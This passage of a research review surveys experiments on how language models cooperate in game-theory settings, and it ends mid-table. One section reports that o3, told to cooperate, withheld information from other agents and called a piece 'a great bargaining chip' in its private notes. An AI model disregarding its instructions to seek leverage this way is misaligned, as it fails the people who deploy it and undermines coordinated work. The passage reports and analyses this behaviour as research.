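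### Partners who cooperate at random

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used much longer games. Llama-2-70b-chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo each played 100 games of 100 rounds against each opponent. Every opponent was a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and these probabilities ranged from 0 to 1 across opponents.

Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated 40% of the time or less, but its cooperation rose steeply once they cooperated 60 to 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with hostile opponents, and did not fully cooperate with one that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated nearly 100% of the time with the opponent that never defected, but less than 30% of the time with every other opponent.

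A grim player would produce the same jump. The models had access to only the last ten rounds, and an opponent that cooperates nine times out of ten has about a 65% chance of defecting at least once in ten rounds, so Llama 3 would usually have had a recent defection to respond to with defection of its own.

These opponents ignore what the model does, so defecting earns more in every round, however friendly the opponent is. A model that cooperates more with friendlier opponents therefore loses points. But the prompt did not reveal that the opponent was random, and cooperating this way is sensible for a player who thinks the opponent might retaliate. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models cooperate at least as much as a typical person. This comparison is loose because it relies on earlier experiments in which people played other people, and so had a reason to cooperate because their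 opponents could react.

A side test shows how a high cooperation rate can come from confusion. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defection within about ten rounds. When its prompt included the whole history of the game, it gradually returned to cooperating, and did so in every round after round 50. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Llama 3 did not return to cooperating. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 handles long prompts poorly and favours positive words such as "cooperate".

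### Recent models in one-shot games

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran both with and without reasoning. They ran every match-up three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. In the prompts, they labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, and asked the model for the probability with which it would play each.

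The four games are a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they match, both receive that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Two players who name 5 get 5 each, but either could name 4 and get 6. The same incentive exists at 4 and at 3, so two players who reason selfishly both end up naming 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, the investor gets nothing and the other player gets 20.

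When the models played these games once, five of the six almost always defected. The exception was GPT-4o (the release of 13 May 2024), which cooperated about half the time, though only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Its explanations do not suggest goodwill. In some cases it recognized that defecting was the better choice but still spread its probability over both actions to "stay unpredictable". Randomizing makes sense in a game like rock-paper-scissors, but here it only lowered GPT-4o's score, and GPT-4o earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected. In another experiment, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time when it answered without reasoning, and much less when it reasoned first.

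Reasoning does not explain the other defections. Gemini 3 Flash defected even when the prompt told it to give only an answer. Qwen3-30B also defected and is not a reasoning model, although its prompt did ask it to think step by step. Where models explained their choices, only a few responses, all by Gemini, made arguments about trust or the common good. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models, which could have passed on the habit of calculating.

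### What changes when the rules change

Tewolde and colleagues then kept the selfish goal and changed the rules. On their scale, 0% is what the players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Rule added to the game | Average payoff on this scale |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record shown | 32% |
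| Changing partners, with the records of their past partners shown too | 23% |
| A mediator that can play for both sides | 70% |
| A binding contract | 80% |

In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players saw the last three rounds. With the payoffs of this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a grim partner is again worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half. The researchers also tried chances of 70% and 90% in the prisoner's dilemma and got similar results, which makes sense because both are well above that threshold.

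Reputation helped much less. In this version, players change partners every round but can look up how a new partner has behaved. The models defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Showing the models more history made matters worse, and so did raising the chance of another round, although a good reputation should be more valuable when more rounds are likely.

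In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. A mediator could make cooperation conditional by cooperating for both players if both delegate their move to it, and defecting for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates would then get 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting, and a player whose partner defects would get 1 either way, so delegating is never worse than defecting. The models had to design the mediators themselves and vote on them, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to the winning design.

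A binding contract goes further by changing the payoffs. Suppose both players of the same game sign a contract under which anyone who defects gives the other player 2 points. A lone defector keeps 1 of the 3 points, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of nothing. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

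Row now gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever Column does. Without the contract, defecting was worth 1 point more in both cases, so any payment above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice. The contract leaves the total points in each cell unchanged. It takes effect only if both players sign, and a selfish player has good reason to sign because both expect to get 1 without it. The payment must be enforceable, or the defector would keep the 3 points.

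The models also wrote their own contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of their proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did, and in the public goods game 94% did. In the trust game, most models achieved this in only half to two-thirds of their proposals. The players vote on the proposals, so a group often needs only one good contract.

High cooperation under a contract is evidence of ability, since the models understood the problem well enough to write rules that solved it and then mostly followed them. It is weak evidence of a disposition to cooperate, because once they have signed, the cooperative action is also the selfish one. Repeated games are a harder test because mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so two players who could do better by cooperating may never start.

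### Paying to prevent a disaster that cannot happen

Models that defect whenever it pays are responding to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that cooperate also respond to them. Six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and every round each player gives nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool. Players keep their remaining units if the group has given at least 120 by the end. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability stated in the prompt.

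If each player gives the fair share of 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player expects to keep 40 × (1 − p), where p is the risk. These amounts are equal when p is one half, so on average a group does best by giving nothing when the risk is lower and just reaching the target when it is higher.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models in four designs. They had six copies of one model play together, repeated this with altered prompts, placed one model among five scripted partners, and mixed two models in one group. When copies played together, Grok 4.20 gave far more than its fair share, while the other four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) each gave about the same amount at every risk above zero. By contrast, in the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of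 90%, and none did at 10%.

The clearest result comes from games with no risk, in which four of the five models still gave units to the pool. Without risk, those units benefit no one, so neither generosity nor caution can justify giving them.

| Average given out of 40 | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, original prompt | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
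| No risk, plainer wording | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| No risk, selfish goal added | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| 10% risk, selfish goal added | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| 90% risk, selfish goal added | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

The original prompt encourages giving. It uses the name "climate account" for the pool, states that the group "must" reach the target and includes two hints at an equal split. Plainer wording made little difference. In a separate test, removing the hints also made little difference, except that Qwen and Grok gave more. A model can work out the equal split from the target, the number of players and the number of rounds.

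A sentence telling the model that only its own final payoff mattered had a much larger effect. Three of the four models that had given units even at zero risk now gave little or nothing there. Yet Claude and Gemini still gave their full share at a risk of 10%, when a player could expect to keep 36 units if no one in the group gave anything, compared with 20 after giving a full share. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

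Ignorance does not fully explain this. In separate calls, the researchers asked which plan paid more on average: giving a fair share and reaching the target, or giving nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but when playing the game they gave about the same amount regardless of the risk. A very cautious player could do both without contradiction, because a catastrophe leaves nothing, but caution cannot explain giving when there is no risk.

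The models could also adapt their contributions to scripted partners. With five partners who gave the maximum every round, Grok contributed another 16.2 units on average after the target was safe. With five who gave nothing, Qwen contributed 12.1 units after the target had become unreachable. Some of this may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt listed past contributions without a running total. The other three models mostly stopped once the outcome was settled, so they did take their partners' behavior into account. For four of the models, the type of partner explained most of the variation in contributions, while the size of the risk explained almost none.

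### Why fixed generosity is weak evidence of ability

Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, but so would six copies of a program that gives 2 units every round without reading the prompt. Cooperative ability includes noticing when a joint effort is worthwhile and adjusting when someone else does too little or too much. A group of copies cannot distinguish this ability from a fixed contribution, because every partner follows the same rule.

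Mixed groups could miss the target because their members followed different rules. Qwen tended to give 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. If all six players give 2 units a round for nine rounds, the pool holds 108 and needs 12 more to reach the target. If Qwen then gives nothing while five Gemini players give their usual 2, the pool ends at 118, one contribution short. Groups of five Geminis and one Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Claude Haiku groups usually reached it even with a Qwen player because they had been giving slightly more than needed all along.

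Grok's groups, like Gemini's, reached the target in every game, but Grok's groups contributed so much more than necessary that each player kept about 5 units on average, when the best possible average was 25.5. Success rate doesn't measure this loss, so by that measure Grok and Gemini are equally good cooperators.

A model that gives its share regardless of the odds might still be a useful partner, since others can rely on it. But giving even in the games with no risk, where it helps nobody, weakens the case that the model is disposed to help others.

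### Fixed and changing partners

People cooperate more when they will meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested whether small open models do the same, using data from an earlier experiment in which people played 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partner kept changing.

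Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87%. Gemma 7B had the largest fall of the five models, from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE both cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%. With a fixed partner, Phi cooperated about as much as people did with changing partners.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Each model played only one 100-round trial per version, so the changes for Llama and Phi could be chance. Gao and Raffo leave repeat runs to future work. The prompt told the models that they were "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", which encourages less calculation. In the changing-partner version, the model's opponent was an agent without memory, unlike the people in the original experiment. The cooperative action, Blue,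 was listed first, so a model that always picked the first option would look like a perfect cooperator. Swapping the colors would help check whether Qwen did this.

Qwen always cooperated and earned 300 points, more than the human average in either version, because its partner always cooperated too. With the same behavior, it would have earned nothing in 100 rounds against a partner that always defected.

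### Neighbors on a network

Network experiments test cooperation among players who interact only with their neighbors. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) placed copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a ring, where each agent kept the same two, four or six neighbors. They compared the ring with a "well-mixed" group, in which agents met at random. In an earlier experiment by Rand and colleagues, people in a ring kept cooperating when the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost was greater than the number of neighbors each person had.

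GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the benefit or the number of neighbors. GPT-4 cooperated more in the well-mixed group than on the ring, the reverse of what people do. Han and colleagues conclude that the models do not recognize the structure they are in.

GPT-4 did react to its neighbors, but not in the way that sustains cooperation among people. On sparse rings it cooperated more when the benefits were high, and its cooperation fell as the number of neighbors grew. In a separate test, the researchers surrounded it with four cooperators and then replaced them with defectors. By the time three of the four were defecting, GPT-4 had almost stopped cooperating. The averages come from only five runs per setting.

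In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a much larger human experiment with nine open-weight models. They ran all nine on a grid of 625 players and found very different levels of cooperation. They continued with Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human one, so its resemblance to people on that measure is partly a result of how they chose it.

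Llama 4 resembled people less closely in individual behavior than in average cooperation. On the grid, people cooperated 36.8% of the time and Llama 4 29.1%, but individual people differed from one another more than twice as much as copies of Llama 4 did. People who had just defected were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had cooperated, while copies of Llama 4 that had just defected on the grid were less likely to.

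The researchers also reshuffled the connections every round, much as Gao and Raffo's second version changed partners. Cooperation on the grid fell for both people (to 29.2%) and Llama 4 (to 23.8%). On a second network, where some players had many more neighbors than others, reshuffling reduced cooperation among people from 40.5% to 32.2% but increased it for Llama 4 from 31.4% to 36.1%. These figures come from single runs of the simulation, though each run has about 600 agents.

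### Does the goal sentence explain the disagreement?

Cooperation in these games ranged from always, for Qwen 2.5, to almost never, for some recent models in one-shot play. The sentences in the prompts that state a goal are an obvious possible cause of this variation.

| | Goal in the main prompt | Rounds | Written reasoning | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | None | 10, known | No | Apparently 1 game per pairing |
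| Fontana and colleagues | "get the highest possible number of points in the long run" | 100 | No | 100 games per opponent |
| Tewolde and colleagues, plain game | "Your objective is to maximize your total points" | 1 | Yes, except Gemini without reasoning | 3 per match-up |
| Huynh and colleagues | None | 10, known | Free-form reply | 10 games per condition |
| Gao and Raffo | "ONLY to maximize your total points over all rounds" | 100, described as "many" | No | 1 per version |
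| Han and colleagues | "You should aim to get as many points as you can" | Described as "about 15" | No | 5 per setting |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | "Your goal is to maximize your own ECUs" (the game's currency) | Number not given | A reason alongside each choice | Mostly 1, with 20 repeats of one analysis |

Gao and Raffo found near-total cooperation in three models, while Tewolde and colleagues found near-total defection with almost the same instruction to maximize points, so the wording of the goal cannot fully explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from whether the game is repeated. In one-shot play, an instruction to maximize points amounts to an instruction to defect. Over many rounds with one partner, cooperating can be the best way to maximize points. With the same goal sentence, *CoopEval*'s models recovered more than half of the possible gains once the game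 was repeated.

That doesn't explain why Qwen 2.5, Falcon and Gemma kept cooperating in Gao and Raffo's games with changing partners, where a player gains little by building trust and the prompt told the models to maximize their points. These are small models that had to answer with one letter, and they may not have connected the goal to the payoffs. *CoopEval*'s models are newer and most of them reasoned before answering, so the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the goal sentence.

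Two of these studies added a goal while keeping the model and the game the same. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in Akata and colleagues' study. In Huynh and colleagues' study, Claude and Gemini nearly stopped giving when the risk was zero, but not when it was 10%. The sentence stating the goal seems to have mattered most where the selfish choice was obvious without weighing odds. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording and no matching sentence about the group's payoff, so the effect could come from having any clear goal or from having a selfish one.

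Other lines in a prompt can influence behavior as much. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told their agents that their neighbors were human, and report that this "substantially affected" behavior. Their instructions also pointed out that a player and a neighbor earn more together if both choose the cooperative color. This is true, but it draws attention to the joint result.

A direct test would be to rerun *CoopEval*'s one-shot games without the goal sentence. If the models then cooperated, their earlier defection would seem to be a result of following the prompt. If they still defected, the selfish goal would be coming from the models themselves.

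## Experiments that change the instructions

Experiments can better isolate the effect of wording by keeping the same model and game and changing only the words. Comparing prompts from different studies cannot do this, because the models and games differ as well. In practice, a new story or character often also changes the model's goal, so readers need to examine the prompts as closely as the results.

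### Assigning GPT-3.5 a character

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested whether GPT-3.5 would play in character. They posted a first version in 2023, and the journal version covers three snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo (0301, 0613 and 1106). They began conversations by describing who the model was supposed to be. The competitive characters included a "ruthless equities trader", the selfish ones a "cunning strategist", the cooperative ones a "diplomatic negotiator" and the altruistic ones a "selfless philanthropist". Control conversations began with "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" or no description.

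Each group had three descriptions, so that no result would depend on a single phrase. Phelps and Russell also varied details that should not matter, such as capital letters, the partner's pronoun, and the names and order of the options. About half of the prompts asked the model to explain its choices. These variations produced 450 combinations of description and details. The model played 72 games of the prisoner's dilemma with each combination, covering four partners, three snapshots, two temperatures and three repeats.

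The prisoner's dilemma lasted six rounds. The model also played the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a partner, who has no say. Giving doesn't change the total amount of money the two players have, so the game measures generosity and is not a social dilemma.

| Character | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma |
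|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The order is the same in both games, but the characters differ more in the dictator game. That makes sense, because a selfish player has no reason to give money away but may have a reason to cooperate with a partner who can respond in the next round.

In the dictator game, the prompt for every character also included the line "the object is to earn money for yourself". Phelps and Russell kept this line even for the philanthropist, so that differences between groups would come only from the character descriptions. The altruistic characters still gave away 44% on average, so a selfish goal in the rules does not always override a description earlier in the prompt.

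The partners in the prisoner's dilemma were four simple programs. One always cooperated and one always defected. The other two played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move, but one opened with cooperation and the other with defection.

With all three snapshots, the cooperative characters cooperated more with partners that opened with cooperation. But they treated the tit-for-tat partner that opened with defection much like the partner that always defected. A player that opened with cooperation and then copied its partner's last move would cooperate in three of six rounds with that tit-for-tat partner, but in only one of six with the constant defector. Perhaps the models stopped cooperating after the opening defection, so the tit-for-tat partner had little cooperation to return, or perhaps they failed to detect the cooperation it did return.

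Phelps and Russell expected the altruistic characters to cooperate with everyone. With snapshot 1106 they did so at least 75% of the time whatever the partner did, but with the two older snapshots they cooperated less with defectors. The selfish characters cooperated more with cooperative partners in the older snapshots, but in 1106 the partner's behavior made no significant difference.

The most strategic behavior came from 0613. Its selfish and competitive characters cooperated more with the tit-for-tat partner that opened with cooperation than with the partner that always cooperated. A self-interested player should do this, because only the tit-for-tat partner punishes defection.

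In the prisoner's dilemma, the control group behaved much like the cooperative group, and Phelps and Russell suggest that conditional cooperation may be the default behavior of GPT models. However, they left out games in which the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer, which removed about 15% of the control group's games and 4% of the cooperative group's. The control group's average would be about 63% if its missing games had all ended in cooperation, and about 48% if they had all ended in defection. The six-point gap between the groups is too small to interpret with so many games missing.

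The descriptions are also close to instructions. One cooperative character "always seeks the best outcome for all parties involved", which leaves little for the model to work out. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3.5 can make choices that match a description, and cooperation produced this way is elicited by definition.

### Keeping the payoffs and changing the story

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, varied the situation and left the model's character mostly unspecified. The five situations were a business meeting, a summit between two countries, talks on environmental rules, two colleagues competing for a promotion, and two friends choosing a code of conduct. They combined each situation with each of four games and ran each combination 300 times on gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, gpt-4 and Llama 2.

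Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games. In the stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice. In snowdrift, each does best by choosing the opposite. In the prisoner's delight, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. All four games were one-shot. The prompts told the models to think step by step but to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning.

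GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight, and mostly defected in snowdrift and the prisoner's dilemma. In the story about friends, however, it always cooperated, whatever the game. Llama 2 also cooperated most in that story, but its choices varied more with both the game and the story. GPT-3.5 usually defected, even in the prisoner's delight, where defecting only loses points. When the researchers asked it to explain one such choice, it wrote that 2 points was higher than 3.

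The stories changed the model's assigned goal as well as the setting. In the business story, the researchers told the model to seek the largest profit for its firm. In the story about friends, they told it to choose what would be "most beneficial for your friendship" and fit its personal values, and the points became a subjective score for both. A model that cooperated under this prompt may have been following a different goal. When GPT-4 explained one of its choices in the prisoner's dilemma, it wrote that "our ultimate goal is to benefit the friendship", which closely matches the prompt.

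Telling GPT-4 about two friends who each want the most points for themselves would separate the effect of friendship from the effect of the goal. Without that version, the experiment shows that the prompt matters but not which part of it matters.

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) repeats the comparison without solving this problem. It estimates that the story about friends raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points over the business story, even after a conservative adjustment. But it uses rates reconstructed from published research, and its games, payoffs and stories match those of Lorè and Heydari, so it is better read as a new analysis of old evidence than as a replication.

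*GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave 14 models realistic stories built around the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (also called snowdrift). When the stories included explicit numerical payoffs, the models chose the Nash equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often and the option that was best for everyone together 10.6 points less often. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, the models defected about 91% of the time on average.

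The numbers may have made the selfish choice easier to find, or they may have made the story look like a game theory exercise. If the models needed the numbers to see the advantage of defecting, a more capable model might work them out from the story alone and defect. If the numbers instead cued the models to treat the story as an exercise, a more capable model might still cooperate in ordinary situations without a payoff table.

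Changing the story around a game doesn't always change how models play. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a "community project initiative" in which community members made investments. Llama-3.3-70B gave an average of 18.8 of its 20 tokens, compared with 18.7 under the original wording. The model o1-mini gave somewhat more than before but still mostly defected. They ran the new version only once, against five runs of the original, so the change for o1-mini may be due to chance. Llama was already giving nearly everything, so the new story could hardly increase its contributions. A story that encouraged selfishness would have been a better test of whether its generosity depended on the wording.

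### Negotiating with and without instructions to cooperate

Two negotiators can both want a deal and still fail to reach one. Suppose a seller would accept any price above 50 and a buyer would pay anything below 80. Both would do better at any price in between than with no deal, but if the seller insists on 78 and the buyer on 52, each ends up with their fallback, which negotiators call the BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement").

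Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, had language models role-play negotiations of this kind. Without explicit instructions to cooperate, the agents' success rate was 50–80% lower than with such instructions, and 50–60% lower than the rates earlier studies found for people.

Jiang and Akçakır also tried to encourage cooperation indirectly, by giving the agents personality traits. Agreeableness had a marginal effect and the other traits had no systematic effect. Phelps and Russell's character descriptions had strong effects on GPT-3.5, but they nearly spelled out what to do. An agent told only that it is "agreeable" still has to decide whether that means making a concession or politely refusing one.

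*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that manner mattered more. In a competition with more than 120,000 negotiations between prompted agents, warmer agents reached deals more often but got a smaller share of the value when they did. Warmth varied along with everything else in the agents' prompts, so the comparison is less controlled than one that adds or removes a single instruction.

That disadvantage for warm agents makes success rates harder to use as a measure of cooperation. An agent that accepts any offer will reach many deals, including some that are worse than its fallback. Jiang and Akçakır's abstract does not name the models, define success or give the number of runs, so it is unclear whether their instructions produced better deals or only more of them. Either way, their agents were much less cooperative by default than GPT-3.5 appeared to be in the prisoner's dilemma.

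### Telling a model that its partner is similar

A prompt can also change behavior by adding a fact about the partner. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told models that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage "similar to yours", from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The game was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with *CoopEval*'s payoffs, 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. The researchers told the models to maximize their own points and reminded them that the other agent was doing the same.

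Nine models each answered ten times at every level of similarity. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all except GPT-4o (the release of 20 November 2024) defected essentially every time. When it did, six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. These six reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

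A simple calculation predicts a switch close to that range. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as you with probability s, and otherwise defects. If you cooperate, you get 2 points when the partner does the same and nothing when it doesn't, for an average of 2s. If you defect, you get 1 point either way. Cooperating is therefore better when s is above one half. The threshold stays the same if the partner sometimes cooperates when it is not matching you.

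To test the calculation, Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 by making each player's cooperation worth 3 points more to the other. Cooperating is then the better choice when 5s > 1, or when similarity is above 20%. As predicted, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma started cooperating at much lower levels of similarity.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the calculation is sound. Neither player's choice affects the other's, so causal decision theory recommends defecting at any level of similarity. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what a similar player will do, and recommends cooperating when that evidence is strong enough. GPT-5.4 mini followed the causal argument and defected even at 100% similarity.

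Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent. Its cooperation rate rose to 70% at 80% similarity, then fell back to zero. The premise that the players were identical led other models to cooperate, but one of Haiku's explanations at 100% similarity was that two identical players would both recognize defection as the dominant move and therefore both defect.

The models' written reasoning shows little concern for the partner. The researchers had another model sort the explanations into 17 categories. Maximizing one's own payoff was prominent at every level of similarity, while maximizing the total for both players was mostly absent. Most of these models cooperated to increase their own payoff. The prompt did not recommend cooperation, but it introduced the score with "Here is the twist," which drew attention to the one fact that could justify cooperating. The result is therefore closer to elicited than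 to spontaneous cooperation.

Some of the effect came from wording alone. Kundu and colleagues also ran a version that gave the partner's difference instead of its similarity, replacing "80% similar" with "20% different", for example. Gemini's behavior barely changed, but Gemma cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated to some extent when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

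The models were also poor at judging whether a score meant anything. In one version, the researchers told them the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have nothing to do with how a partner makes decisions. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized such scores as noise, and even so, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67% when the score was 100%. Someone could exploit these agents by inventing a high score and then defecting.

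In a three-player public goods game, Gemini still cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude never cooperated. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity, both partners match a player's choice only a quarter of the time. But one matching partner brings half the benefit of two, so cooperating again has the higher expected payoff when similarity is above 50%. The models' reluctance therefore looks more like difficulty with this calculation than a response to worse odds.

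When the scores were based on how the models had actually answered test questions, the results depended heavily on the test. With scores from questions about morality or personality, the models gained about 72% of the extra payoff that full cooperation would have given them over mutual defection. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, the models almost always defected because their answers to the test often differed. But agreement on expert questions is weak evidence of whether two agents will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

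### When instructions to cooperate are not enough

In Wu and colleagues' guessing game, an instruction to cooperate produced complete agreement after one round of talk. The strongest evidence that such instructions can fail comes from Yadav and colleagues' data-sharing experiments. Some models there did not fully cooperate, even though they were instructed to and lost nothing by helping.

The ten agents start with 100 different pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. Agents can send unlimited messages for free, and they keep a copy of any piece they send. Only the agent that submits a task earns money from it.

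The best policy is for each agent to ask for every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent can ask for and receive pieces in one round and submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in 20 rounds. The program that set the ceiling averaged 204, because agents accumulated copies and sometimes already had what they needed.

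The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of that ceiling, averaged over about five runs per condition. Under "Software asks" and "Software answers", the software handled that half of the exchange and the agents handled the other. The last two columns give the results when the researchers added a short protocol or a payment for sharing.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Software asks | Software answers | With protocol | With payment |
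|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could do the work but were unwilling to share. All three came close to the maximum when the software answered requests, but stayed below 20% when they had to answer them themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, and GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both.

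These totals do not cleanly separate inability from unwillingness. When the software sent the requests, agents still had to submit their own tasks, and the three OpenAI models often failed to do so even when they had all four pieces. The share of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted fell from 95% under the ordinary prompt to 61% with automatic requests, and GPT-5-mini's share fell from 95% to 71%. Withholding information cannot explain these failures. The stream of automatic requests may have distracted the agents or crowded their prompts.

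There is better evidence that o3 withheld information deliberately. The agents wrote private notes each round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting oneself first. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The rules did not reward bargaining, and o3 could have shared the information without losing it.

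The notes support the same diagnosis only weakly for GPT-5-mini (8%) and not at all for o3-mini (0.1%). A phrase search can miss other wordings of the same idea, and a model's notes may not reveal why it acted. Still, o3's behavior is consistent with its notes, since it answered only 60% of the requests it received under the ordinary prompt.

Under the protocol, agents were to request what they needed, send information to anyone who had asked for it, and submit tasks immediately. The payment was $1,000 for each piece of information shared, compared with $10,000 for a completed task. Yadav and colleagues expected the protocol to help models that lacked competence and the payment to help models that were unwilling.

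The results for o3 fit that expectation. The protocol raised its output by 83%, and the payment nearly tripled it. Even when directly instructed to send information on request, o3 answered 57% of requests, no more than before. Its output rose largely because it submitted more of the tasks it had ready, up from 45% to 73%. With the payment, it answered 69% of requests.

GPT-5-mini does not fit this pattern, because the protocol helped it more than the payment did, even though the test with automatic requests indicated that it was unwilling to share. The protocol also includes an explicit instruction to share, so it can help a model that misunderstands what "cooperate" requires as well as one that lacks skill. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clearest case of a model that could not do the work, improved only from 31% to 37% with the protocol.

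The effect of the payment is also ambiguous. The researchers had to mention sharing again when they offered the payment, which may have reminded the agents to share. A version that praised sharing without paying for it would show how much of the gain came from the payment.

The ordinary prompt may also have encouraged rivalry, because it cast the agents as workers at a company and displayed a board with everyone's revenue. When Yadav and colleagues hid the board, public system messages and the agents' earlier private notes, GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49% and o3's by 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. Because all three were hidden at once, the revenue board may not have caused any of these changes.

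Still, telling a model to cooperate is not enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 received the same instruction in the same environment, and one completed almost five times as many tasks as the other.

### What a contrast between prompts can measure

These experiments differ in ways that also affect how much room the wording has to work.

| | Models | Stated goal | Rounds | Talk | Written reasoning | Runs |
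|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phelps and Russell | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0301, 0613 and 1106 | Earn money for oneself (dictator game) | 1 or 6 | No | In about half of the prompts | 3 per setting |
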